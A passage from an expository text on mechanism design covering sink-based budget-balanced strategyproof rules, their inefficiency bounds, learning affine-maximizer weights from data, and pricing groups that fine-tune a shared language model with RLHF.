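|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, money burned | C (park) | 2 pays 1 and 3 pays 3 | 0, 3, 3 | 6 |
| Person 1 is the sink | C (park) | 3 pays 1 to person 1 | 1, 4, 5 | 10 |
| Person 2 is the sink | A (opera house) | 1 pays 5 to person 2 | 1, 5, 1 | 7 |
| Person 3 is the sink | B (school) | 2 pays 4 to person 3 | 2, 1, 6 | 9 |

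Payments within the group cancel out, so with a sink the sum of the benefits equals the total value of the chosen building. Choosing the sink at random gives an average total of 8.67, compared with an attainable 10. This is better than choosing the best building and burning 4 in payments, and in this example each resident is also better off on average.

### Why someone has to be ignored

Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and participants may value each of them at any number strictly between −M/2 and M/2. Nath and Sandholm's first theorem is that every deterministic, strategyproof, budget-balanced and neutral rule then has at least one sink. The Green–Laffont result follows, because an efficient rule gives everyone the same positive weight and so has no sink.

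The first of the proof's two steps uses Mishra and Sen's theorem, by which a neutral strategyproof rule must be a neutral affine maximizer even when values are bounded. By revenue equivalence, the payments must then have the weighted VCG form, hᵢ − Oᵢ(a)/wᵢ, which leaves only the amounts hᵢ to choose.

The second step shows that no choice of these amounts balances the budget if all the weights are positive. The simplest case has two neighbours with equal weights and a project that each of them values at either 2 or −3. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Person 1 pays h₁ minus person 2's value for the winner, and person 2 pays h₂ minus person 1's value for it. These payments sum to zero only if h₁ + h₂ equals the winner's total value. There are four cases, and the number in brackets is the other person's report:

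- Both report 2, the project goes ahead, and h₁(2) + h₂(2) = 4.
- Person 1 reports 2 and person 2 reports −3, nothing happens, and h₁(−3) + h₂(2) = 0.
- Person 1 reports −3 and person 2 reports 2, nothing happens, and h₁(2) + h₂(−3) = 0.
- Both report −3, nothing happens, and h₁(−3) + h₂(−3) = 0.

Adding the first and last equations gives 4, while adding the middle two gives 0. Both sums contain the same four amounts, so the equations contradict each other.

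If the weights are positive but unequal, different values lead to the same contradiction. For more than two people, Nath and Sandholm choose values at which the project goes ahead only if everyone except the last person gives the higher of two reports. Each case in which the project fails yields an equation with zero on one side. Substituting these equations one after another removes the last person's report from all the unknown amounts. That report still affects the payments when the project goes ahead, so a slight change in it unbalances the budget. The proof still works with extra alternatives, because everyone can value them at zero.

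The theorem needs three alternatives because Mishra and Sen's result does. With only two, an odd number of people can hold a majority vote in which nobody pays, nobody gains by lying, and everyone's vote counts. But a majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal, and in a large group this can waste almost half of the value at stake.

### How much value a sink can cost

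Nath and Sandholm measure the damage by taking the worst possible table of valuations:

inefficiency = largest value of (best total − total of the chosen alternative) / (n × M)

Here n is the number of participants and M is the width of the range their values lie in. One person's values for two alternatives can differ by almost M, so n × M is roughly the most a group could lose if everyone got their worst alternative instead of their best.

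The second theorem is that every rule covered by the first has an inefficiency of at least 1/n, and that a rule with one sink and equal weights for everyone else has an inefficiency of exactly 1/n. Such a rule picks the best alternative for the others, so any loss comes from the sink's values, which differ by at most M between alternatives. The worst case occurs when the others are almost indifferent and the sink is not.

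A second sink can double the loss, and unequal weights among the others can also increase it. Suppose the range is 10 wide, and two of the non-sinks have weights of 2 and 1. The one with weight 2 prefers the park by slightly more than 5, the other prefers the school by almost 10, and everyone else except the sink is indifferent, so the park wins. If the sink also prefers the school by almost 10, the group loses almost 15, whereas under equal weights it could never lose more than 10.

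Values in the city run from 0 to 6, so we can take M to be about 6. With person 2 as the sink, the residents lose 3, which gives 3/(3 × 6) = 1/6, compared with a worst case of 1/3 for three people.

The bound shrinks as the group grows, and Nath and Sandholm conclude that the inefficiency vanishes in large groups. This is true of the loss per person, but the total loss can still be M however many people take part, and the sink can bear all of it.

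A more common measure divides the total value achieved by the best total available, and sink rules do much worse on it. Suppose the sink values the opera house at 5 and everything else at 0, while two others value the school at 0.01 and everything else at 0. The city builds the school, for a total value of 0.02, when the opera house would have given 5. Nath and Sandholm prefer their own measure partly because the ratio makes sense only when values are not negative, and partly because it falls almost to zero in cases like this one, even if the rule ignores only one person out of thousands. Which measure is better depends on whether one person's loss should count for less in a larger group.

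### Drawing the sink at random

The simplest random rule gives each participant a 1/n chance of being the sink. It remains strategyproof and budget-balanced because both properties hold whoever is drawn. With two alternatives, it roughly halves the inefficiency, to n/2 (rounded up) divided by n², or about 1/(2n).

To see where the half comes from, suppose the range is 10 wide and there are five residents. Three prefer the school to the park by almost 10, and two prefer the park by almost 10, so the school is ahead by about 10. If the sink is a school supporter, two people remain on each side, and a tiny difference in the strength of their preferences can make the park win, which loses the city about 10. If the sink is a park supporter, the school wins and the city loses nothing. Choosing the sink at random therefore gives an expected loss of about 6, compared with 10 if the sink is fixed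 and happens to be a school supporter.

The gain disappears when there are more alternatives than participants. Nath and Sandholm's proof relies on a table like this one, in which values range from 0 to 10:

| | Library | Pool | Theatre | Stadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The library is the best choice, with a total value of 27 against 20 for each of the others. If person 1 is the sink, the other two choose the pool, which is worthless to person 1. If person 2 is the sink, they choose the theatre, and if person 3 is, they choose the stadium. The city loses 7 whoever the sink is, and the loss approaches 10 as the library's values approach 10. Changing how the sink is drawn can't reduce the loss, so the inefficiency is again at least 1/n. The original example, with three residents and three buildings,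 falls between the two results.

A rule might do better by choosing a sink whose exclusion does no harm. A person is *irrelevant* if the others favour one alternative over every other by more than M in total, since nothing this person could report would then change the choice. Nath and Sandholm consider a rule that makes an irrelevant person the sink if there is one, and otherwise picks the sink at random.

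This rule is not strategyproof. Let values for alternatives a, b and c run from −5 to 5, and let ties go to a. Person 1's values are 5, 0 and −5, while persons 2 and 3 both have −5, 0 and 5. If everyone is honest, nobody is irrelevant. Person 3 ends up with 5 if person 1 is drawn, −5 if person 2 is drawn, and 5 if person 3 is drawn (−5 from alternative a plus a payment of 10), for an average of 1.67. But if person 3 reports 0, −5 and 5, the combined lead of c among persons 2 and 3 rises from 10 to 15. Person 1 becomes irrelevant, c wins for certain, and person 3 gets 5. (Nath and Sandholm describe the same two reports with the gain running the other way, which the arithmetic does not support.)

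Nath and Sandholm's repaired version first draws a default sink, then looks for an irrelevant person among the rest without using the default sink's report. If it finds one, that person becomes the sink instead. They state that this rule is strategyproof, but strategyproofness seems to fail when some people are more likely than others to be the default.

Suppose there are two alternatives, the range is 10 wide, and person 1 is always the default sink. Person 1 prefers b by 9, and persons 2, 3 and 4 prefer a by 1, 8 and 3. Persons 3 and 4 together favour a by 11, which is more than the range, so person 2 is irrelevant and becomes the sink. Person 1's opposition then counts, and person 3 has to pay 6 to get a. If person 3 claims to prefer a by only 6, nobody is irrelevant, person 1 stays the sink, a still wins, and person 3 pays nothing.

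Nath and Sandholm show that when each participant is equally likely to be the default sink, the repaired rule loses exactly as much value as the plain random draw on every table, so efficiency is no reason to choose it over the draw.

Random rules need not use sinks. To see how much better rules without sinks might do, Nath and Sandholm studied the smallest case, two people and two alternatives, and measured the worst expected loss as a fraction of M. This loss is 1 with a fixed sink and at least ½ under any strategyproof rule that picks the sink at random. When the two people disagree, each wants the other to be the sink, so their probabilities of being picked cannot depend on their reports, and the best fixed probabilities are equal.

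For random rules in general, Nath and Sandholm framed the search for the best rule as a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve well. They allowed only a few evenly spaced values, which leaves out some opportunities to lie and some bad cases, so the computed loss can't exceed the true loss. With three possible values, they proved that the loss is at least 1/7. With up to 13 values, the computed bound rose above 0.2 and appeared to level off well below 0.5. The best random rule for two people therefore loses between 0.2 and 0.5, and nobody has yet written down a rule that achieves the lower figure.

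People may also not accept a lottery. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026), a note first written for a 2015 research programme, remarks that randomized rules would be unacceptable in many real applications. It considers a planner who has a finite list of possible valuations and knows how likely each one is. For a fixed number of participants, a computer can quickly find the best randomized rule that balances the budget and leaves nobody worse off. The open problem is whether a computer can also quickly find the best deterministic rule with these properties.

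### Films and jokes

Worst cases may be rare, so Nath and Sandholm tested the random sink on real ratings. They used MovieLens, which has about 20 million ratings of 27,278 films by 138,493 people, and Jester, in which 24,983 people each rated at least 36 of 100 jokes. They repeatedly drew random groups of 10 to 210 people, treated the ratings as valuations, and calculated how much value the group would lose on average.

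The loss was about a fifth of the worst-case bound for groups of 10 and just over a hundredth of it for groups of 210. This comparison uses the bound for two alternatives, which is 0.05 for 10 people and about 0.0024 for 210. There were far more films than people, so the bound that applies is twice as high and the gap is wider than reported.

The film results deserve some caution because most people have not rated most films, and Nath and Sandholm filled each gap with a random draw from the other ratings of the same film. MovieLens contains ratings for only about 0.5 per cent of all pairs of person and film. Even after they dropped films with fewer than ten ratings, most of the ratings in the film experiment must have come from these draws. Filling gaps this way makes people's tastes look more independent of each other than they are. If a real group splits into two camps of similar size,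 one person's absence is more likely to change the outcome. Jester is the better test because it has far fewer gaps.

The experiment measures how much worse the choice gets when one person is left out. It doesn't test whether people would report honestly, because nobody paid anything or had a reason to lie.

Nath and Sandholm also looked at the worst sink in each group, the person whose exclusion caused the greatest loss, and found that this loss was close to the theoretical bound. A group that picks its sink at random will usually lose little, but it can lose nearly as much as the bound allows.

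### What the sink gets

Being ignored is not always a burden, because the sink never has to pay and often receives money. In the first example, persons 2 and 3 both do best when they are the sink, with final benefits of 5 and 6, but person 1 would rather have person 3 in that role.

But the payment depends only on how much the other participants disagree with one another, so it doesn't compensate the sink for its loss. In the library example, person 1 as the sink gets a pool worth nothing to them instead of a library worth 9. The other two both want the pool, so neither changes the outcome for the other, neither pays, and person 1 receives nothing. If person 1 hated the pool, they would be even worse off and still receive nothing. The sink does worst when everyone else agrees, which is the situation of a minority facing a united majority.

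With only two participants, there is never any payment, and having a sink amounts to making the other person a dictator.

Neutrality doesn't protect the ignored participant, because it concerns only the alternatives. Choosing that participant at random treats people equally before the draw, and the bad luck may even out over many decisions. But in a single important decision, someone still has no say. Payment helps only if money can make up for the outcome. That is an assumption of quasi-linear utility, and a person with a moral objection may reject it.

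The planner would do better to pick someone who hardly cares about the decision, because ignoring an indifferent person does not make the decision worse for the group. The planner cannot ask who that is, because if the answers affected who became the sink, people would have a reason to distort them, as with the irrelevant-sink rule. The planner has to choose on some other basis, such as records of past decisions. The money could also go to an outsider, but for the group this is the same as burning it.

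The earliest version of the idea left out far more people. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proposed asking only a random sample of the population whether to go ahead with a project. The government pays subsidies to make honesty worthwhile, and their cost grows with the square of the sample size. Green and Laffont found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their simulations, the best sample was 238 people out of a million. They acknowledged that a mistake "affects all the people who were omitted from the sample".

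### Keeping everyone's weight positive

A group that refuses to ignore anyone could instead choose efficiently and burn the surplus. Nath and Sandholm compared this with using a sink by taking a weighted sum of the value lost through a bad choice and the money lost through imbalance, for any fixed positive weights. No deterministic, strategyproof and neutral rule can make this combined worst-case waste shrink faster than 1/n when there are at least three alternatives and no limit on values. A sink already achieves that rate. Nath and Sandholm leave open whether some other rule wastes less for a group of a given size.

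Another approach is to return as much of the money as possible without affecting incentives. Ruggiero Cavallo proposed in 2006 that each of the n participants receive 1/n of the smallest total the VCG payments could reach, given the others' reports. A person's own report cannot affect this refund. The method works well in single-item auctions, where at most 2/n of the price remains undistributed.

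In the city, redistribution returns nothing, because each resident could have reported some valuation that would have left nobody decisive, so the smallest possible total is zero. More generally, *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) points out that redistribution can leave a large imbalance for some valuations, because it does not require the budget to balance.

Better refunds are possible when the decision is whether to build a single project. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) proved that a deterministic, strategyproof and efficient rule can keep almost all of the benefit within the group as the number of people grows, without ever running a deficit. This settled a question open since 2012. The best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values approached only half of the benefit.

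The right refund depends on how far the reported values fall short of the project's cost, but a person's own report affects this shortfall. Guo's rule therefore estimates the shortfall for each person by replacing their report with one drawn from the others and averaging over the draws. It then estimates the error of that estimate, then the error of the correction, and so on. A small extra charge covers any remaining deficit.

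This result is about the limit and does not provide a practical scheme. For a million people, the method would use about ten rounds of correction, and the proof would still allow a loss of roughly two thirds of the reported value, which is a weaker guarantee than the earlier one. The result also covers only two alternatives, so it does not conflict with Nath and Sandholm's bound.

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* keeps both the efficient choice and an exactly balanced budget by making the payments uncertain. In this paper, Odahara (2026) has the planner announce two payment formulas in advance and pick one after the reports are in, by a procedure that does not depend on them. Applied to the city, the method could give these payments:

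| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Formula X | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formula Y | −4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Under either formula, the residents pay only one another. The larger of each person's two possible payments is their VCG payment, so someone who always expects the worst has the same reasons to be honest as before. But the formulas are not strategyproof on their own. If people knew the probability of each formula, they could calculate their average payment, and the guarantee would fail. Odahara proves that when everyone knows and shares the same probabilities, the method works only for rules whose budgets already balance. The scheme therefore depends on people being pessimistic and not knowing these probabilities.

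If everyone knows how the values are distributed, the planner can instead use a scheme developed in 1979 by Kenneth Arrow and, separately, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. It is efficient and balances the budget, but honesty is each participant's best strategy only on average, not for every set of reports by the others.

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much a planner must know to make honesty each person's best choice, whatever the others say, while leaving nobody worse off than under the status quo. Knowing the largest total gain that any alternative offers over the status quo is enough. If building nothing is worth 0 to everyone and the planner knows that the best building is worth 10 in total, she can set payments that leave each resident with 3.33. Person 1 receives 3.33, person 2 pays 0.67 and person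 3 pays 2.67. If she knows only that the total lies between 8 and 12, she can still avoid a deficit, but some money may be left over. Nakamura proves that exact balance is impossible when the payments must work for more than one possible total, so the planner needs the precise figure.

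## Learning the weights from data

A planner who makes many decisions for the same residents can use her records to see whose values she could have ignored with the least loss in total value. Balcan and colleagues study this as a learning problem. The designer picks weights that would have given a high total value on the valuation tables from past decisions, then uses those weights for new decisions. Total value is the unweighted sum of everyone's values for the chosen alternative. Because the weights are set before anyone reports, and weighted VCG payments make honest reporting best under any fixed weights, learning the weights does not affect incentives within a new decision.

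Budget balance requires a sink, so the planner can't use equal weights. She has to choose the sink, and she may also want to adjust the other weights to make up for its absence from the weighted total. With equal weights she would have nothing to learn, because the equal-weight rule already picks the alternative with the highest total on every table.

Suppose her records contain only the table for the opera house, the school and the park. She then picks person 1 as the sink, because the city still gets the best choice, the park, without person 1's report.

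If person 2 had to be the sink for some other reason, adjusting the other weights could still lead to the park. Persons 1 and 3 choose the opera house when their weights are equal, but they choose the park if person 1's weight is below five sixths of person 3's.

Sometimes adjusting the weights removes the loss entirely. If persons 1 and 2 always had identical values, the planner could make person 1 the sink and double person 2's weight. The weighted totals would then equal the plain totals, so the rule would be efficient on every such table and still balance its budget. Nath and Sandholm's lower bound on the loss still holds because it concerns the worst possible table, which here would be one where the two disagreed.

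With few records and many weights, the planner may overfit by choosing weights that match chance features of past decisions and do badly on new ones.

### How a table divides up the weights

Balcan and colleagues assume that each table is drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. For each permitted choice of weights, they compare the rule's average total on the records with its expected total on a new table, and they call the largest gap the *estimation error*. If this error is at most 0.05, the weights that did best on the records have an expected total within 0.1 of the best possible, however the designer found them.

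Such guarantees are harder to prove here because a tiny change in a parameter can have a large effect. With person 2 as the sink and person 3's weight at 1, raising person 1's weight from 0.83 to 0.84 switches the choice from the park to the opera house and lowers the total from 10 to 7.

Balcan and colleagues' solution is to hold the table fixed and look at what happens as the weights vary. On the city's table, the opera house is ahead of the park when

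6w₁ − 4w₂ − 5w₃ > 0

Replacing ">" with "=" gives a flat surface through the origin in the space of weights, with the opera house ahead on one side and the park on the other. Each pair of alternatives has one such surface, so m alternatives have m(m − 1)/2 of them. Together they divide the space into regions. The order of the alternatives is the same throughout a region, so the winner and its total value are constant there.

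With person 2 as the sink and w₃ = 1, the three surfaces reduce to three values of w₁. The opera house ties with the school at 0.25 and with the park at 0.83, and the school ties with the park at 2. Only the tie at 0.83 changes the winner, because at the other two values the third alternative beats both of the tied ones.

A set of N tables has N times as many surfaces as a single table. These surfaces divide the infinitely many possible weights into a finite number of regions, and all the weights in one region give the same winners on all N tables. On these tables, the designer is therefore effectively choosing from a finite list of rules, and the longer the list, the more easily she can overfit.

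### Pseudo-dimension

The standard measure of a class's flexibility is its *pseudo-dimension*. A class *shatters* a set of tables if each table can be assigned a target total so that, however the tables are divided into two groups, some permitted weights put every total in the first group above its target and every total in the second below. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. A flexible class is risky because weights that give good results on one group of tables can give bad results on all the others.

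Counting regions gives an upper limit. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide N tables into two groups, and each needs a region of its own. By a classic result, K surfaces through the origin of an n-dimensional space produce at most (eK/n)ⁿ regions when K is at least n, where e is about 2.718. With two alternatives there is one surface per table, so shattering N tables requires

2ᴺ ≤ (eN/n)ⁿ

This fails once N is more than about 3.1 times n. With 10 alternatives the limit is about 10.3 times n, and with 100 it is about 17.9 times n. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most of order n ln m, which is the bound that Balcan and colleagues state. (Their general theorem, applied as written, gives the slightly weaker n ln(nm), and the finer count of regions used here closes the gap.)

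They also prove that the pseudo-dimension is at least n/2. Their example has six participants, two alternatives and three tables. All values are zero except these, where 0.1 could be any positive number below ½:

| | Values alternative 1 at 1 | Values alternative 2 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | Participant 1 | Participant 4 |
| Table 2 | Participant 2 | Participant 5 |
| Table 3 | Participant 3 | Participant 6 |

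Let the target be ½ for every table. The total on table 1 exceeds the target if participant 1 has a weight of 1 and participant 4 has a weight of 0, because alternative 1 then wins with a total of 1. If the two weights are swapped, alternative 2 wins with a total of 0.1, which is below the target. Nobody has a stake in more than one table, so the designer can make this choice separately for each, and all eight combinations are possible. The class therefore shatters three tables with six participants and, by the same construction, n/2 tables with n participants.

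So the number of alternatives has little effect on the pseudo-dimension, while the number of participants has a large one.

### How many past decisions are enough

A standard theorem, given in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions* (2015), converts pseudo-dimension into an amount of data. Let d be the pseudo-dimension, H the width of the range in which total values lie, ε the permitted error, and δ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Then a sufficient number of tables is of order

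(H/ε)² × [ d ln(H/ε) + ln(1/δ) ]

The data needed thus grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. Halving the error a little more than quadruples it.

Balcan and colleagues compare the full class with a much simpler one, in which exactly one participant is the sink and everyone else has a weight of 1. This class contains only n rules. With total values scaled to a range of 1, its error is at most √(ln(200n)/(2N)) with 99 per cent probability. The table below shows how many past decisions suffice for an error of 0.05 with two alternatives:

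| Participants | One sink, equal weights for the rest | Any weights with at least one sink |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 370,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 3.7 million |

The theorem leaves out a constant factor, which the right-hand column sets to 1, so the column shows how the data requirement grows rather than its exact size. The figures also rest on an upper bound, and a typical distribution may need less data. The requirement still grows much faster in the full class, where going from 10 participants to 1,000 multiplies it by about 100, compared with only 1.6 in the simple class.

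With 100 people, an error of 0.05 is also too large to distinguish a good sink from a bad one, because the loss from a single sink is at most 0.01 of the total range.

In the simple class, the designer can avoid this problem by computing the loss from a given sink for each past table, which is the best available total minus the total of the alternative chosen without that person. This loss always lies between 0 and M, the width of the range of one person's values, so the same formula applies with M as the range. For 100 participants, about 2,000 tables are then enough to estimate the average loss from every sink to within M/20. This doesn't work for the full class, where unequal weights can lead to losses far greater than M.

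### The joke experiment

To show that the difference between the two classes can matter, Balcan and colleagues ran an experiment with Jester, the collection of joke ratings that Nath and Sandholm also used. They rescaled the ratings to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and picked two jokes, numbers 7 and 15. From the raters they took two groups:

- 870 people who rated the first joke at least 0.35 and the second at most 0.
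- 1,677 people who rated the first joke at most 0 and the second between 0 and 0.15.

They then built 500 valuation tables for 1,000 imaginary participants. In table 1, participant 1 has the ratings of a random member of the first group, participant 501 has those of a random member of the second group, and the other 998 value both jokes at zero. In table 2, participants 2 and 502 are the ones given ratings, and so on. This is the six-participant construction on a larger scale, with real ratings in place of 1 and 0.1.

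For sample sizes from 100 to 600, they drew tables at random and set weights that overfit. At each sampled table, the enthusiast for the first joke got a weight of 1 and the mild fan of the second joke got 0, and these weights were reversed at all other tables. The resulting rule picks the first joke at the sampled tables and the second joke at the rest. Since the first joke has a much higher total value on average, the rule does well on the sample and badly elsewhere.

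Balcan and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each sample size and averaged the gap between the sample and the full distribution. The average gap was larger than the theoretical limit on the simple class's error, which falls from 0.25 for 100 tables to 0.10 for 600. A sample large enough for the simple class can therefore be too small for the full class.

Even without running the experiment, one can see that the error equals the share of tables missing from the sample multiplied by the average difference in total value between the two jokes. A sample of 100 draws misses about 82 per cent of the 500 tables. Even 600 draws miss about 30 per cent, because many tables come up more than once.

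The experiment shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often it does, because Balcan and colleagues constructed the bad weights by hand. A designer who started from equal weights and made one person the sink would have done at least almost as well on the sample, and would also have done well on new tables. Each participant has a stake in only one table out of 500, so it hardly matters who the sink is. The extra freedom of the full class therefore adds risk here with almost no benefit.

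In a parallel experiment with auctions, the extra freedom did increase earnings. The best single minimum price for all bidders earned 0.38 on average, while the best individual minimum prices earned 0.57, but the richer class again needed more data.

The overfitted rule has 500 sinks. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether a rule with only one sink could do as badly, but it seems that it could. If all but one of the zero weights become very small positive weights, the enthusiast still decides the sampled tables and the mild fan still decides the others, apart from near-ties. The same change works in the six-participant example, where weights of 0.01 and 1 have the same effect as 0 and 1. Requiring a single sink therefore does not protect against overfitting unless the other weights are restricted too.

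### Finding the weights in practice

The bounds hold for any method of choosing weights, but they don't supply one. Checking every region is impractical for more than a few participants. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts parameters in small steps towards a better result. Here the total value is constant within each region, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

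*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) gets around this by replacing the single winner during training with a blend of all the alternatives, in which those with higher weighted totals have larger shares. The shares are calculated with softmax, which makes each one proportional to e raised to the alternative's weighted total.

In the city with person 2 as the sink, giving the other two people weights of 1 produces weighted totals of 7 for the opera house, 4 for the school and 6 for the park. The blend is then about 71 per cent opera house, 4 per cent school and 26 per cent park, and its average value to the residents is 7.85. If person 1's weight drops to 0.9, the opera house still wins, but the blend's value rises to 8.24. Gradient descent would therefore keep lowering the weight, and below 0.83 the park wins. After training, the auction again picks the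 option with the highest weighted total, so it is fully strategyproof.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, contrast this with neural networks that learn an auction's choices and payments freely. Training usually penalizes those networks for the largest gain from lying that a search can find. If the search misses the best lie, the auction seems more truthful than it is. An affine maximizer needs no such search, but it allows a narrower class of rules. An and Du also cite a proof that, for some affine maximizer auctions, simple paths connect the solutions where training might get stuck, with little loss along the way. This may explain why gradient descent works well on them.

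Unlike neutral affine maximizers, these auctions are designed to maximize the seller's revenue, use learned bonuses for particular ways of dividing the goods, and need no sink because the seller keeps the money. To adapt the method, a designer would have to remove the bonuses, maximize total value instead of revenue, and train once for each possible sink.

Recent work has focused on correlated values. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two bidders want one item and their values always add up to 1. A seller who sees bidder 2's report can work out bidder 1's value and charge exactly that, so bidder 1's price should fall as bidder 2's value rises, but under weighted VCG payments it can only rise or stay the same.

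Their remedy is an extra charge that depends only on the other bidders' reports. This uses the freedom in choosing hᵢ, so reporting honestly remains each bidder's best strategy. With two bidders, two items and strong correlation, revenue rose to 0.85, from 0.75 under the earlier method of *A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (2023). With five bidders, five items and weaker correlation, it rose only from 1.02 to 1.04. In the first setting, the charge left some bidder with a loss in 2 per cent of cases, and letting such bidders withdraw reduced revenue to 0.83.

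A group that only wants a good choice has no use for the extra revenue, but it can still benefit from correlation. The weight given to one participant can also account for another's values, as with the two residents who have identical tastes.

Researchers in this area can easily get enough data because they simulate the tables. Sun, Xia and colleagues trained for 32,000 steps with 1,024 or 2,048 tables per step, and few groups have records of that many real decisions.

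Another option is to keep equal weights and learn the refunds. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) does this for auctions of identical items. It looks for refund formulas that return as much money as possible on average without running a deficit. Guo describes similar work with neural networks, including one study of public projects. This approach doesn't have to ignore anyone, but it balances the budget only approximately.

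A different problem is inferring the weights somebody else has been using. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, suppose that a policymaker has repeatedly chosen between two options whose value to each person is known. They consider a family of rules that includes the weighted sum, the weighted product and the lowest individual value. If the weights are known and only the type of rule is unknown, the number of choices needed to learn the rule grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people, so learning individual weights takes many choices in this problem as well.

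### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the same participants each time, because each weight belongs to a particular participant. This is reasonable for the departments of a company that share an AI model, but much less so for the public. If each of a million users were a participant, the pseudo-dimension would be at least 500,000, and every past table would need a valuation from all of them. A developer could treat a few large groups of users as the participants instead, but the sink would then be a whole group. The records would also have to show who gave which answer, and An and Du note that data on people's preferences about AI replies often don't.

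It also assumes that past and future tables come from the same distribution. Neutrality helps a little, since the weights don't refer to particular alternatives and can be applied to replies nobody has seen before. The weights can still go out of date if people's tastes change. In the example of the two residents with identical tastes, doubling person 2's weight works only while they agree. An and Du point out that AI developers keep retraining a model on people's feedback, so the replies people are asked to judge also change as the data comes in.

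Finally, the recorded values have to be true. A strategyproof rule gives people a reason to be honest if they care only about the current decision, but not if they know that today's report will affect tomorrow's weights. Suppose the planner announces that she will make the sink whoever could have been ignored with the smallest loss. If everyone reports honestly, that is person 1. But if person 1 reports a value of 10 for the opera house instead of 6, ignoring them appears to cause a loss of 1, while ignoring either of the others appears to cause none, so person 1 keeps their say in future decisions.

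If the city is using equal weights and VCG payments at the time, person 1 loses 3 on the current decision by lying. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many decisions lie ahead. If the data comes from a survey with nothing at stake, person 1 loses nothing by lying. If the city already has a sink, the person serving as the sink had no reason to fill in past reports carefully, because those reports had no effect on anything. The planner still needs those values to work out the total.

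An and Du describe research on repeated auctions in which bidders learned to exploit a seller who updated the rules from past bids, even without fully knowing how the seller updated them. An and Du list protection against this as an open problem. The planner could take the precaution of learning only from people who will not be affected by the result, but this conflicts with the first assumption, since she needs to know about the people whose weights she is setting.

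## Charging groups that fine-tune a shared language model

Sun and colleagues study a provider that trains one language model for several groups and charges them for their influence on it. The groups might be departments of a company, or hospitals in the same city, that want similar things from a model but differ in emphasis. Training a separate model for each would cost too much. Instead, each group reports what it wants, and the provider uses all the reports to train the shared model and set each group's charge.

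*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further to change its replies. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the *reward model*. The reward model gives any reply a score that estimates how much people would like it. The developer then trains the original model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In Sun and colleagues' setting, each group provides its own reward model.

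### One model for two departments

Each group reports its reward model and its number of members. The provider then looks for the model θ that maximizes

w₁v₁(θ) + w₂v₂(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ)

Here wᵢ is the reported size of group i, and vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that one of its members gets from the model's replies. D(θ) is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is zero for the starting model itself and grows as the probabilities of the replies move away from their original values. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is

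D(θ) = λ × [ sum over all replies x of θ(x) log( θ(x) / θ₀(x) ) ]

where θ(x) is the probability that the model gives reply x, θ₀ is the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a company has four engineers, who like detailed replies, and five sales staff, who slightly prefer brief ones. To keep the arithmetic short, there is one prompt with two possible replies:

| | Members | Reward for the detailed reply | Reward for the brief reply |
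|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sales staff | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total, counting every member | | 5 | 4 |

With the KL penalty, the best model gives each reply with probability proportional to its starting probability times e raised to the power of the reply's total divided by λ. If λ is 1 and the starting model gives each reply half the time, the odds of the detailed reply become e⁵ to e⁴, or about 2.7 to 1, so the trained model gives it 73 per cent of the time.

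Treating a group's size as part of its valuation is more accurate than treating it as a weight of an affine maximizer, because a designer has to fix the weights before anyone reports, and here the groups report their own sizes. The engineers as a group value a model at four times what one engineer does, and the rule adds up these group values with a weight of 1 each.

### The drift penalty as a bonus

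In the formula for an affine maximizer, −D(θ) is the bonus κ. Three of the possible models show its effect:

| Share of detailed replies | Weighted sum | Bonus κ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the starting model) | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 73% | 4.73 | −0.11 | 4.62 |
| 100% | 5.00 | −0.69 | 4.31 |

A neutral affine maximizer would pick the last model, which has the highest weighted sum. The provider's rule picks the second because it is closer to the starting point.

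The same reports can therefore lead to very different models. If the starting model gives the detailed reply 10 per cent of the time, the trained model gives it 23 per cent of the time. If it starts at 90 per cent, it ends at 96. The rule becomes neutral only if the provider drops the penalty, because any real penalty treats the starting model differently from the rest. (If the starting model gave every possible reply the same probability, the rule would at least treat all replies alike, though still not all models. No useful language model is like that.)

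Providers have good reasons to keep the penalty. A reward model is only an estimate, and long training against it tends to produce odd replies that score well but that nobody wants. The penalty limits this and also protects the general abilities that all the groups rely on. But it gives the provider a say in the outcome, since the provider chooses both the model the groups start from and λ, which limits how far they can move it.

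### What a group gains by lying when nobody pays

If the provider charges nothing, the engineers can gain by reporting rewards of 1 and 0 instead of their true rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. The totals become 6 and 3, and the model gives the detailed reply 95 per cent of the time. Measured by their true rewards, the engineers' value rises from 2.46 to 2.91.

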